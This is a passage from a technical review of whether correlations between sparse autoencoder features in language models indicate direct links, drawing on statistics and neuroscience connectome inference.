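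Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with that of 114 regions in another person's brain. Activity in the two brains can't be connected, so about 5 per cent of the correlations should pass a 5 per cent significance test. Without a correction, 40 of them (35 per cent) passed, compared with three when the researchers applied their correction.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested a standard method for finding neurons that represent the value an animal assigns to an action. The method identified 42 per cent of simulated neurons that did represent such values. It also identified 42 per cent of simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task, when slightly under 10 per cent should have passed by chance. Because the two rates were equal, a positive result in these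 simulations was not evidence that a neuron represented value.

The same could happen to features that stay on for long stretches of text. Sun and colleagues found features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that are active over many consecutive tokens and seem to follow whatever the passage is about. One such feature followed facts about casinos in one text and healthcare in another. If two features are each constant within a passage, a sample of 1,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each contains 1,000 independent observations, not a million.

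Autocorrelation makes the estimated correlation noisier but, unlike mixed text, does not shift it in a particular direction. Adding passages reduces this noise much more than adding tokens from the same passages.

The corrections also have limits. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a test based on effective sample size, but the test is for stationary series, meaning those whose statistical properties stay the same throughout. A web page that changes from prose to code halfway through does not meet that condition.

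### A shared scale

Features can also correlate because one quantity, such as the length of a token's activation vector, makes many feature activations larger at the same time. An SAE normally scores a feature by taking the inner product of the activation vector and the feature's encoder direction, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A token with a longer vector therefore gets a higher score for every feature that points even roughly the same way.

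Suppose that two features have activations s·u and s·v, where s is a shared scale and s, u and v are independent. If s, u and v each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the two activations correlate at 0.44. If u and v averaged zero, the correlation would be zero. In most SAEs, activations cannot be negative, so their averages are above zero and a shared scale will make them correlate.

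Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this scale is mostly irrelevant to the network. Most modern transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP component uses it, but an SAE usually takes the vector before this rescaling. In their experiment, swapping the directions of vectors between random pairs of tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping the lengths.

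They then trained two kinds of SAE on Qwen3-8B, each with 65,536 features. One used the standard inner product and the other relied mainly on the cosine. Features in the standard SAE that had no close match in the other were active 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors as on the quarter with the shortest. For the unmatched features of the cosine SAE, the ratio was 4.7.

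The effect on co-activation can be large. Suppose two features are each active on 2.2 per cent of the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors and on 0.1 per cent of the rest, and are independent within each group. They will be active together 3.1 times as often as they would be if they were independent across all tokens. The arithmetic is the same as in the code example, except that tokens are grouped by vector length instead of type of text.

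Vector length is a property of the network, but it affects the features mainly because of how the SAE calculates its scores. Length is not always noise. Naihin and Stambler tested how well the single best feature could classify text. The cosine SAE did better on seven of eight tasks, but the standard SAE did better on sentiment, where they suspect that length carries useful information. Besides changing the SAE, researchers can subtract the shared signal from the residual stream before calculating correlations.

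### How SAEs mix correlated features

SAEs can create correlations of their own by combining features that tend to occur together. Here, a "latent" is an entry in the SAE's dictionary, and a "feature" is the property that the latent should represent. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test SAEs on artificial data, where they choose the features themselves.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built activations from five features with perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was active in 40 per cent of samples, so a sample had two active features on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of features 1 to 4, which were uncorrelated with one another.

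An SAE that could use an average of two latents per sample learned all five features correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set another SAE to the correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 latents per sample. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a component of feature 0. The component was negative when the correlation was −0.4 instead, and the latents did not mix features when there was no correlation.

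Mixing happens because it reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE can use one latent per sample, and that the first of two features is active alone in 40 per cent of samples, both are active in another 40 per cent, and neither is active in the rest. Each active feature has size 1.

A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second one whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. A latent that points halfway between the two reconstructs the joint samples perfectly and leaves an error of 0.5 when the first feature is alone. Its average error is 0.2, so the wrong latent has half the error of the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the SAE can use too few latents, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so some small change to it reduces the error.

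The same happened in a larger simulation with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. With a limit of 11 latents per sample, the SAE learned the true features. With 18, it still learned many of them. With 5, every latent was a mixture of features. Choosing by reconstruction error would still have favored this SAE over one with the correct latents and the same limit, because its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88.

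Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the directions of the latents, not their co-activation, but the directions affect co-activation. In the five-feature experiment, the latents for features 1 to 4 all came to contain some of feature 0. Whenever feature 0 is active, it raises the scores of all four latents, so these latents could correlate with one another even though the features they represent do not.

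The evidence from language models is less direct. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAEs detected known concepts best when around 200 latents were active per token. Below that number, the latents' directions also started to overlap much more, as in the simulations. Many publicly available SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents per token.

An SAE with too few latents has a similar problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging (*Feature Hedging*, 2025). They trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, then added 64 new latents to each SAE and trained it further. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones learned, further training should remove those parts from the old latents. This happened at every size, and most strongly in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer.

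In one case, a single added latent learned to respond to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had been partly a CSS latent.

Absorption is a different fault that occurs when one feature is a special case of another, and it can turn a positive correlation negative. For example, a latent for US cities may fail to respond to New York and Detroit because those cities have their own latents. Suppose a general feature is active on 25 per cent of tokens and a specific one on a fifth of those. The two features correlate at 0.40. If the general latent is off whenever the specific one is on, the latents correlate at −0.11.

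Hedging gets worse with fewer latents and absorption gets worse with more, so changing the number of latents does not solve both problems. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs in which the two faults partly cancel out, but they do not expect this to remove either completely.

Sometimes an SAE represents one quantity with two latents. Sun and colleagues found that latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens usually have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. One latent represents the quantity's positive values and the other its negative values. The two will rarely be active together, so one could appear to suppress the other.

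### Competition for a fixed number of places

Many SAEs use TopK, which keeps the k highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. If k is 32 and the indentation latent has the 33rd highest score on a leading space in a Python file, the latent will be inactive there. With the same score, it would be active on a token where fewer other latents score higher.

If exactly k of N latents are active on every token, and all are active equally often, the average correlation between two latents is −1/(N − 1). With five latents this is −0.25, which could dominate the correlations measured in a small simulation. With 16,384 it is −0.00006, too small to matter on average. But other latents' scores mainly affect whether a latent is active when its own score is close to the top-k cut-off, so particular pairs could have much stronger negative correlations than the average.

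A variant called BatchTopK chooses the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. Whether a latent is active on one token then depends on which other tokens are in the batch. To avoid this, Levinson set a fixed threshold for each latent before counting co-activations.

BatchTopK can also produce positive correlations. Naihin and Stambler point out that tokens with long activation vectors get higher scores and so take up more of the batch's active slots. Many latents will be active together on those tokens and fewer on the others.

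### Overlapping directions

Even a correct set of directions can give misleading activations if the directions overlap, as they do in superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the reconstructed value of feature i in a simple autoencoder as:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where w is a feature's direction, f is its true value, b is a constant, the sum runs over all the other features, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have an inner product of 0.3, then a text that mentions December adds 0.3 to the value for Christmas, whether or not it mentions Christmas. A negative b can cancel small leaks of this kind.

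Prieto and colleagues found that training can make the directions of correlated features overlap, because when one feature's activity leaks into the reading of another, the other is usually active too. They trained autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Words that occurred together ended up with overlapping directions, especially when the autoencoder had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

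The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as researchers had already found in language models. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they applied principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, to the word records. In this case, the circle came from the text and required no computation about months.

The arrangement of feature directions can closely follow correlations in the input. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small networks in each of several conditions and compared the angles between their feature directions. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the angles in separately trained networks correlated at 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and at 0.80 when the inputs had global correlations.

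Similar directions are therefore not independent evidence that two features are linked. *The Geometry of Concepts* found that SAE features with more similar directions also had higher φ, and that this relationship was stronger in layer 12 than in layer 0. Leakage between the directions could explain this, or the network may place features close together because they co-occur in text. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), likewise concludes that researchers should interpret the arrangement of features together with feature statistics and how the network was trained.

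### Text, network or tool?

Mixed domains and autocorrelation come mainly from the text. Vector length and overlapping directions come from the network, although the text influences both. The distortions from firing rates come from the measure of co-activation, while mixing, absorption and competition come from the SAE. To find out whether the text, network, measure or SAE is responsible for a correlation, a researcher can change one and keep the others the same, for example by running the same network and SAE on a corpus with a different share of code.

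Levinson kept the network and text the same and changed only the SAE, adding a training penalty that discourages latents whose directions are easy to build from a small set of shared directions. The average size of φ fell by 7.5 per cent. Four ordinary SAEs that he trained separately differed by only about 0.5 per cent on this measure, so variation between training runs does not explain the fall.

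The latents themselves vary a good deal between SAEs, which the average doesn't show. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. About 35 per cent of the latents in one SAE for Pythia-160M had no counterpart in any of several others. Two SAEs could therefore have the same average co-activation but differ in which pairs are linked, or even in which latents they contain.

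## Does conditioning on other features leave only direct links?

Neuroscientists who record brain cells have much the same problem as researchers who study features. Two neurons can correlate because they share an input, or because a chain of other neurons connects them. Sutera, Joly and colleagues (2014), in *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging*, argue that partial correlation should detect only direct associations, because it measures dependence given all the other neurons. Their argument assumes that the activity is jointly Gaussian, that the recorded neurons include every common cause, and that each neuron varies somewhat independently of the others. Learned features do not meet these conditions, and the lack of independent variation is the most basic problem.

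### The input determines every activation

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a series of functions:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are layers of activations and Y is the output. Nothing inside the network is random, so the same input always produces the same activations. They vary only because researchers run the network on many inputs, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also points out. All correlation between features therefore comes from differences between inputs.

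In a language model, the input at a given token is all the text up to that point. If a researcher holds that text fixed, every feature has a single value and zero variance, so the correlation between two features is 0/0, which is undefined, even if one feature strongly drives the other. Conditioning on the full input therefore removes all evidence of direct links along with the influence of the text.

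Chatbots give different answers to the same question mostly because they choose each token at random after the network has calculated its activations. The activations can also differ slightly. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines attributes this to variation in how many requests a server processes together, which changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers. The activations normally don't vary when a researcher runs identical batches on the same system.

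Determinism can hide direct links even when the researcher conditions on only part of the computation. In an example from *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023), X determines Y exactly, and Y affects Z. Once X is known, Y gives no further information about Z, so Y and Z are independent given X despite their direct link. The PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs, would therefore delete the edge between Y and Z. It would also delete the edge between X and Z, because they are independent given Y, leaving Z with no edges. According to *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021), only an intervention can identify a variable like Y, by breaking its dependence on its causes.

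An SAE feature is a variable of this kind, since the SAE calculates it from the activation vector. *Factored space models* (2024) gives a similar example in which Y is the average of a list of numbers and Z is Y plus noise. Z is independent of the list given Y, and independent of Y given the list. Conditional independence therefore can't show whether a later layer responds to a feature or to the coordinates from which the SAE calculated it.

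### Signal and noise correlation

Brains respond differently each time they receive the same stimulus, which lets neuroscientists remove the stimulus's influence. *Encoding of Naturalistic Stimuli by Local Field Potential Spectra* describes the usual calculation. Researchers present each stimulus many times and average the responses. The signal correlation is the correlation between two sets of these averages across stimuli, and it measures shared tuning. To get the noise correlation, researchers subtract the averages and correlate what remains across repetitions of one stimulus.

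Two neurons that both respond to vertical lines have a high signal correlation. If the same line is shown repeatedly and both neurons tend to respond more strongly than usual on the same presentations, they also have a positive noise correlation, which their shared preference for vertical lines cannot explain.

Noise correlations are useful evidence of a direct connection, but they do not prove one either. In the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons with positive noise correlations are more likely to be directly connected, and stimulating one has a more positive effect on the other. However, *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex* attributes positive noise correlations to a mixture of common input and direct connections.

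Running a language model 300 times on the same text gives 300 identical values for each feature, so there is no noise correlation to measure, and every correlation between features is a signal correlation. A researcher could add random noise to the activations, but that would be an intervention.

Signal correlation can still give some information about wiring. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, traced the connections of 148 neurons in a mouse whose brain activity they had recorded. Each neuron had higher signal correlations with its partners than with neurons that came within five micrometres of its axon, the fibre that carries its output, but formed no connection with it. Artificial recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, developed a similar pattern when trained on a simple classification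 task. Disrupting connections between similar units harmed the networks' performance more than disrupting random connections.

That is a tendency across many pairs, so it does not identify which correlated pairs are connected. Units in a recurrent network can also affect others in the same layer, which features in a transformer cannot do within a single pass.

### What researchers can hold fixed instead

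Holding the full input fixed leaves nothing to measure, so a researcher has to condition on less than that. One option is a coarse description of the input, such as the language, the topic or the position in the text. Any correlation that remains could come from a link or from a difference in the text that the description misses.

In a hypothetical corpus, 5 per cent of tokens are Python and 5 per cent are other code. Two features are each active on 39 per cent of Python tokens and 1 per cent of all other tokens, and are independent within each of these two groups. They correlate at 0.24 across the corpus and at 0.23 within code, so labelling tokens as code or not code barely helps. Labelling them as Python or not Python removes the correlation. No level of detail is guaranteed to leave only direct links. More detailed labels remove more of the text's influence, but also leave less variation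 in which a real link could show up.

Another option is to condition on the other features in the same layer. Features in the same layer cannot affect each other within a single pass, so a remaining correlation between two of them is never a direct link. The two may share an earlier source that no other feature in the layer captures.

Two features can also have a nonzero partial correlation when they share no source. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent features in an earlier layer, and let three features in the current layer be A = U₁ + e₁, B = U₂ + e₂ and C = U₁ + U₂ + e₃. Each e stands for other aspects of the input that vary independently, and every U and e has variance 1. A and B are uncorrelated, but their partial correlation given C is −0.2.

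Large SAEs make it even harder to condition on a whole layer. An SAE with 16,384 features trained on Pythia-160M would calculate all its scores from the same 768 numbers. Before the ReLU sets negative scores to zero, each score is a linear function of those numbers plus a constant, so the scores' covariance matrix has no inverse, no matter how much data there is. The ReLU breaks most of the exact linear relationships, but the features still depend entirely on those 768 numbers.

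Researchers can also condition on earlier layers. If two features in one layer still correlate after conditioning on features from the previous layer, those earlier features omit or misrepresent something that both depend on. A perfect description of the earlier layer would leave no correlation, because that layer determines both features. The description would have to cover previous tokens too, since attention heads bring in information from them.

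For an early feature A and a later feature B, the researcher can measure their correlation while holding the other features in A's layer fixed. Any remaining correlation means that A helps predict B in a way the others do not. Of these options, this one comes closest to testing for a direct link, but only if the other features capture every source that A and B share.

### Missing and badly measured causes

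In the earlier common-cause example, where X and Y each equal Z plus noise, conditioning on Z reduced their correlation from 0.5 to zero. Suppose the researcher has only a proxy for Z, equal to Z plus noise of the same variance. X, Y and the proxy all correlate at 0.5 with one another. The partial correlation between X and Y given the proxy is (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.33, so two thirds of the original correlation remains.

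If the proxy's noise has variance v, the remaining correlation is v/(1 + 2v). A proxy whose noise has a tenth of Z's variance still leaves a correlation of 0.08. With a large sample, a researcher would correctly find that this correlation differs from zero, but could wrongly conclude that X and Y are directly linked.

SAE features are often proxies because they mix several properties. In simulations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlation between one feature and four others from −0.5 to 0.5, while allowing the SAE slightly too few active latents. The latents for the other four features took on more of the first feature as the correlation became stronger, whether positive or negative. The SAE is therefore likely to be worst at measuring the features that most need a correction for shared causes.

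If no feature represents the cause, conditioning leaves an even more misleading pattern. Suppose ten features each equal the same missing cause plus independent noise, again with equal variances. Each of the 45 pairs then has a partial correlation of 0.1, even though no feature affects another. Epskamp and Fried note that an unmeasured cause tends to produce a fully connected cluster like this. They also warn that a partial correlation network cannot rule out such a cause, because direct links and an unmeasured cause can fit the data equally well.

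Neuroscientists often cannot record every relevant neuron. According to *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), any connection inferred from an incomplete recording mixes direct effects with effects that pass through hidden neurons. Even its unusually complete data cover only 189 of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. In the calculations of *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017), hidden paths have a significant effect when connections are moderately strong and researchers record only a small fraction of the neurons.

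One remedy is to include unmeasured causes in the statistical model. In *Improved Estimation and Interpretation of Correlations in Neural Circuits*, Yatsenko, Josić and colleagues (2015) recorded nearly every neuron in small volumes of mouse visual cortex, usually 150 to 350 cells at a time. They presented each stimulus 100 to 300 times to measure noise correlations. They fitted a model that combined direct interactions between a few pairs of neurons with hidden variables that could affect many neurons. Across 27 recording sites, this combined model predicted held-out data better than models with only interactions or only hidden variables.

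At one site with 292 neurons, the fitted model had 72 hidden variables and inferred direct interactions between 7.2 per cent of pairs. When Yatsenko and colleagues selected the same number of pairs with the strongest ordinary correlations, only 27.7 per cent of them matched the inferred interactions, so conditioning produced a very different network.

It may also have been more accurate. Neurons mostly connect locally, and partial correlations fell more steeply with the distance between neurons than ordinary correlations did. But Yatsenko and colleagues had no map of the actual connections to check this against. They had also removed the average response to each stimulus before fitting the model, which is impossible with features because subtracting the response to each input would leave only zeros.

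### Near copies

When an SAE learns two features for one concept, conditioning on one of them can hide what the other does. Suppose that A and its near copy A′ correlate at 0.95, and that each correlates at 0.6 with a third feature, B. The partial correlation of A and B given A′ is:

(0.6 − 0.95 × 0.6) / √( (1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.6²) ) = 0.12

The correlation of A′ and B given A is also 0.12. A researcher who keeps only partial correlations above 0.2 would conclude that neither A nor A′ is linked to B. If the SAE had not learned A′, the researcher would have found a correlation of 0.6 between A and B, even though the language model is the same.

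*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) describes a similar problem in climate data, where measurements at neighbouring points are nearly indistinguishable. Such nearly deterministic relationships can violate faithfulness, the basic assumption in causal discovery that variables are conditionally independent only when the causal graph implies it.

Near copies also occur across layers, because the residual stream carries information forward. If a researcher conditions on all features in several layers, an early feature may lose most of its partial correlation with a later one simply because an SAE at a layer between them has learned a near copy.

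Combining near copies into one variable before calculating partial correlations would help. Near copies are fairly easy to find because their partial correlation with each other is high. It is 0.92 for A and A′ given B, and Epskamp and Fried treat values above 0.8 as a sign that two variables are nearly redundant. It is less clear how to handle features that overlap only partly, such as one for Python and one for code in general.

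### Intermediate and later features

If A affects B only through an intermediate feature M, a partial correlation of zero given M correctly indicates that A has no route to B that avoids M, but it would be wrong to conclude that A doesn't affect B. In a transformer, everything that passes from layer 3 to layer 20 goes through the layers in between. Conditioning on a complete set of layer 10 features, covering every token, would therefore hide every effect of layer 3 on layer 20.

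Conditioning on an intermediate feature can also reveal a link. Let M = A + e₁ and B = M − A + e₂, where A and the noise terms have variance 1. A raises B through M and directly lowers it by the same amount, so A and B are uncorrelated. Their partial correlation given M is −0.58. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) uses cancelling paths like these to illustrate how faithfulness can fail.

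A later feature can be a collider, or common effect, of the earlier features that contribute to it. Leaving later features out of the calculation avoids this problem, but a researcher can still condition on one by accident when choosing which tokens to study. Epskamp and Fried warn that selecting part of a sample by the value of a common effect is equivalent to conditioning on that effect.

The resulting correlation can be very strong. Suppose A and B are independent, each is active on 10 per cent of tokens, and C is active exactly when at least one of them is. Among tokens where C is active, A and B correlate at −0.9. Similarly, two unrelated features that can each cause a refusal could be negatively correlated if a researcher collects only prompts that the model refuses to answer.

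### Sparse activations

SAE features are zero on most tokens, so they are far from Gaussian, and a partial correlation of zero does not show that two features are independent. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) discusses relationships that involve three variables at once. For example, suppose A and B are independent and each is active half the time, and C is active when exactly one of them is. Every marginal and partial correlation among the three is zero, although any two of them determine the third.

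Sparsity can also hide simpler links between features. Even when one rare feature always suppresses another, their correlation is so close to zero that sampling error in a large dictionary's partial correlations can easily hide it.

Two features can have a nonzero partial correlation even when they are conditionally independent. Suppose that two earlier features are each active on 10 per cent of tokens, independently of each other. When at least one of them is active, X and Y each have an 80 per cent chance of being active, independently of each other. Otherwise, X and Y are inactive. The marginal correlation between X and Y is 0.76, and controlling for the earlier features still leaves a partial correlation of 0.15. This is because linear regression adds the effects of the two earlier features, but X and Y are no more likely to be active when both earlier features are active than when only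 one is.

Statisticians often transform skewed data to make them look Gaussian, but Epskamp and Fried note that on/off data remain on/off after any such transformation. They recommend the Ising model for on/off data and leave open how to handle graded variables with a true zero, such as a symptom that some people do not have at all. An SAE feature's activation is also such a variable.

### The record in neuroscience

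The best evidence for the argument comes from the Connectomics Challenge, a contest to infer the connections between simulated neurons from their activity. Sutera and colleagues won with a method based on partial correlation. They reported results for four networks, each with 1,000 neurons and about 15,000 connections. Each neuron had a simulated fluorescence recording with 179,500 time points.

They first processed the recordings to isolate brief peaks of activity and to give less weight to moments when much of the network was active. They then ranked all the pairs of neurons by partial correlation. These are the results for one network:

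| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, unprocessed recordings | 0.777 | 0.070 |
| Ordinary correlation, processed recordings | 0.886 | 0.153 |
| Partial correlation, processed recordings | 0.931 | 0.326 |
| Full winning method | 0.943 | 0.403 |

AUROC is the probability that a connected pair ranks above an unconnected one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC summarises how many of the highest-ranked pairs are connected. Guessing gives about 0.015 because only 1.5 per cent of pairs are connected. On processed recordings, partial correlation had about twice the AUPRC of ordinary correlation. But processing mattered more, since ordinary correlation on processed recordings easily beat partial correlation on unprocessed ones.

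Sutera and colleagues submitted 145 entries while tuning the full method, and they believe it overfits the simulator. They expect the simpler version to work equally well on new data. Neither version can reliably identify which neuron in a pair affects the other, because partial correlation is symmetric. This limitation would matter less for features in different layers, because the architecture already determines the direction.

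More recent methods can also estimate connection strength. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) reports that, in a spiking network with known connections, true and inferred strengths had a correlation of 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones.

The contest gave partial correlation advantages that it would not have with learned features. It provided recordings of every neuron, and most pairs had no connection. In a dense layer of an artificial network, every unit typically feeds into every unit in the next layer. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) remarks that the resulting causal graph is not very informative. It suggests that a sparser graph may describe the network on a narrower set of inputs, such as pictures of cats, because those inputs activate only some units. A direct link may therefore matter only for certain kinds of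 input.

Correlations can also differ greatly from wiring in real nervous systems. Researchers have mapped all the connections in *C. elegans*, but *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* found that the number of synapses between two neurons poorly predicted how their spontaneous activity correlated. Measurements of how signals spread from individually stimulated neurons predicted the correlations best.

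The most serious difference between the contest and a language model is that external input is the source of all the variation in a language model's activity. Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya say in *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (2017) that partial correlation distinguishes direct from indirect effects among recorded neurons, but has the same limitations as ordinary correlation in dealing with external inputs, because an unrecorded stimulus that reaches two neurons can make them look connected. *Objective and efficient inference for couplings in neuronal networks* (2018), which used a different method, likewise found that inference in cultured neurons became less accurate when the neurons received external stimulation.

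## What have conditional measures found in trained networks?

Most researchers who draw networks of a trained model's neurons use ordinary correlation. *Functional connectomes of neural networks* (2024) lists partial correlation as an alternative but favours Pearson's coefficient, partly because it takes little computation for large models. The few studies that hold something else fixed mostly date from 2026. Some condition on every other feature they measure, and others correct for a single shared signal.

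### Several features for one concept

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that SAEs spread over several features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for days of the week form a circle and those for years form a helix, both smooth shapes called manifolds. The SAEs had no single feature for the year. Some features responded to its last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

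Finding such groups without labels requires looking at which features are active together. But features can be active together because they represent the same manifold, or because they represent separate concepts that often appear in the same text. Some features are also active on almost every input, so they co-activate with every other feature.

To separate these cases, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model to the features' on/off states and grouped features by their couplings, which control for the other features. They decided against the precision matrix because SAE activations are not Gaussian. (An Ising model need not describe activity at all. *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (2025) derives one directly from a network.)

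Bhalla and colleagues say that couplings capture direct interactions, but the coupled features are not directly linked, because they all come from one layer. At most, a strong coupling shows that two features describe the same thing.

The sign of a coupling depends on how the SAE divides up the manifold. If the same few features are active for every day of the week, their couplings are positive. If each day has its own feature, the couplings are negative, because a token about Monday is rarely also about Tuesday. The SAEs for Llama mostly fell between these extremes, and their couplings had mixed signs.

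The method therefore groups features by the size of their couplings and ignores the sign. This could put unrelated features together. For example, a feature for French grammar and one for Python keywords also exclude each other, so their coupling will be negative unless other features account for the exclusion.

Bhalla and colleagues fitted the model by pseudo-likelihood, with a penalty on large couplings. They chose the strength of the penalty using the score that Epskamp and Fried recommend, with γ = 0.5. They then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the features into communities, which are groups whose members are more strongly connected to each other than expected by chance. They also checked that the activations in each community varied mainly along a few directions, as they should if the features represent one manifold.

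### A benchmark without co-occurring concepts

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. They defined 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. To make a sample, they picked a random point on each of four randomly chosen manifolds, then added the four vectors and a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million samples, allowing between 3 and 25 active features per sample.

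The couplings recovered the manifolds, since they were strong between features for the same manifold and weak between features for different ones. The pattern was clearest with about 8 to 16 active features. With fewer, several manifolds shared the same features, and with more, the features for one manifold split into separate groups. The same data can therefore give different couplings depending on how the SAE is set up.

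The benchmark does not test whether an Ising model can separate joint representation from co-occurrence, because no two manifolds appear together more often than chance. Picking exactly four of the 48 manifolds each time gives every pair a slight negative correlation of −0.02. Ordinary correlation might therefore have found the same groups. A harder test would make a particular circle and sphere appear together often, then check whether the method still puts them in separate groups. SynthSAEBench lets researchers set such correlations.

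TopK also causes a mathematical problem, because a coupling of zero is equivalent to conditional independence only if every combination of active and inactive features is possible. When exactly eight of 512 features are active on every sample, the states of any 511 determine the last one. In the logistic regression for that feature, making all the couplings more negative and raising the field to match always improves the fit, so only the penalty stops the couplings from growing without limit.

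*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) proves that a related method recovers the exact couplings when the data come from an Ising model. This guarantee doesn't apply to SAE activations, which do not come from an Ising model.

### Nine features in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the residual stream at layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They also intervened on the manifolds by gradually moving the activation from the average for one day towards the average for the next, and the model's predictions changed smoothly too. This is good evidence that the manifolds affect the output, but they located the manifolds using labelled prompts rather than couplings.

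They then compared five ways to measure the similarity of two features. For each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), they used labelled prompts to choose three features. A good measure should give high values to pairs of features for the same concept and low values to pairs for different concepts.

| Measure | What it compares | Controls for other features? | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
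| Decoder cosine similarity | The directions of the two features | No | Failed |
| Pearson correlation | The sizes of their activations | No | Failed |
| Pointwise mutual information | The rate of joint activation against the rate expected under independence | No | Neither among the clearest nor a failure |
| Conditional co-activation probability | How often one feature is active when the other is | No | Among the clearest |
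| Ising coupling | Their on/off states, given all the others | Yes | Among the clearest |

This comparison covers only nine features. They form 36 pairs, and in only nine of those pairs the two features belong to the same concept. Bhalla and colleagues judged the results from heat maps and did not calculate a score.

Conditional co-activation probability did as well as the Ising model, which complicates the case for conditioning, because this measure conditions only on the other feature in the pair. In the earlier example, two features share nothing except being more common in code. The measure would make them look related, because the second is active on 2.9 per cent of all tokens but on 14 per cent of the tokens where the first is active. It also gives the highest possible value to any pair in which one feature is always on. It may have done well despite these flaws because all nine features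 were specific to one concept.

Pearson correlation's failure is hard to interpret because, unlike an Ising coupling, Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the activations and doesn't control for other features. It also barely changes with exclusion between rare features, unlike the log odds ratio. The log odds ratio doesn't control for other features either, so including it would have shown whether the improvement came from conditioning or just from a better scale. Pointwise mutual information, the closest substitute in the comparison, did less well than the couplings, which is weak evidence that conditioning helped.

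The choice of concepts also made the task easier, because days, colours and temperatures are not especially likely to appear together. Temperatures and months would have been a better test, since weather reports mention both.

### When no feature represents the common cause

Even a perfectly fitted Ising model can account only for causes that some feature represents. In the code example, if the SAE has no feature for code, the coupling between the two features equals their log odds ratio, 1.8. If the SAE has a feature that is active on every code token and nowhere else, the coupling is zero. If that feature is active on only half of the code tokens, chosen at random, the coupling is 0.86.

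The model factors out indirect correlations only if they pass through other features in the model, though Bhalla and colleagues write that it factors out indirect correlations "by construction". Two concepts that appear together for a reason no feature captures will stay coupled, and the method may put them in the same community.

This matters most when the method finds something new. Bhalla and colleagues applied it to an SAE with 32,768 features, which make about 537 million pairs. It recovered groups they already knew about, for temperature, colours and political bias, and found another for uncertainty in scientific text, such as measurement error and imprecision. The features in this new group may represent one scale from certain to uncertain, or separate ideas that scientists tend to mention in the same paragraph. Moving the activation along the supposed scale would help to decide between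 these explanations, as it did for days and temperatures.

Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", because many SAE features respond to more than one concept, which blurs the co-activation data.

### Removing one shared signal from attention heads

Li and colleagues used a much simpler correction in their study of attention heads. They measured each head's activity at a token as the length of the vector that it adds to the residual stream. One version of their network uses the ordinary Pearson correlation between these lengths. The other first removes the length of the residual stream:

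xᵢ(t) = ‖oᵢ(t)‖

r(t) = ‖R(t)‖

partial correlation of heads i and j = r(xᵢ, xⱼ | r)

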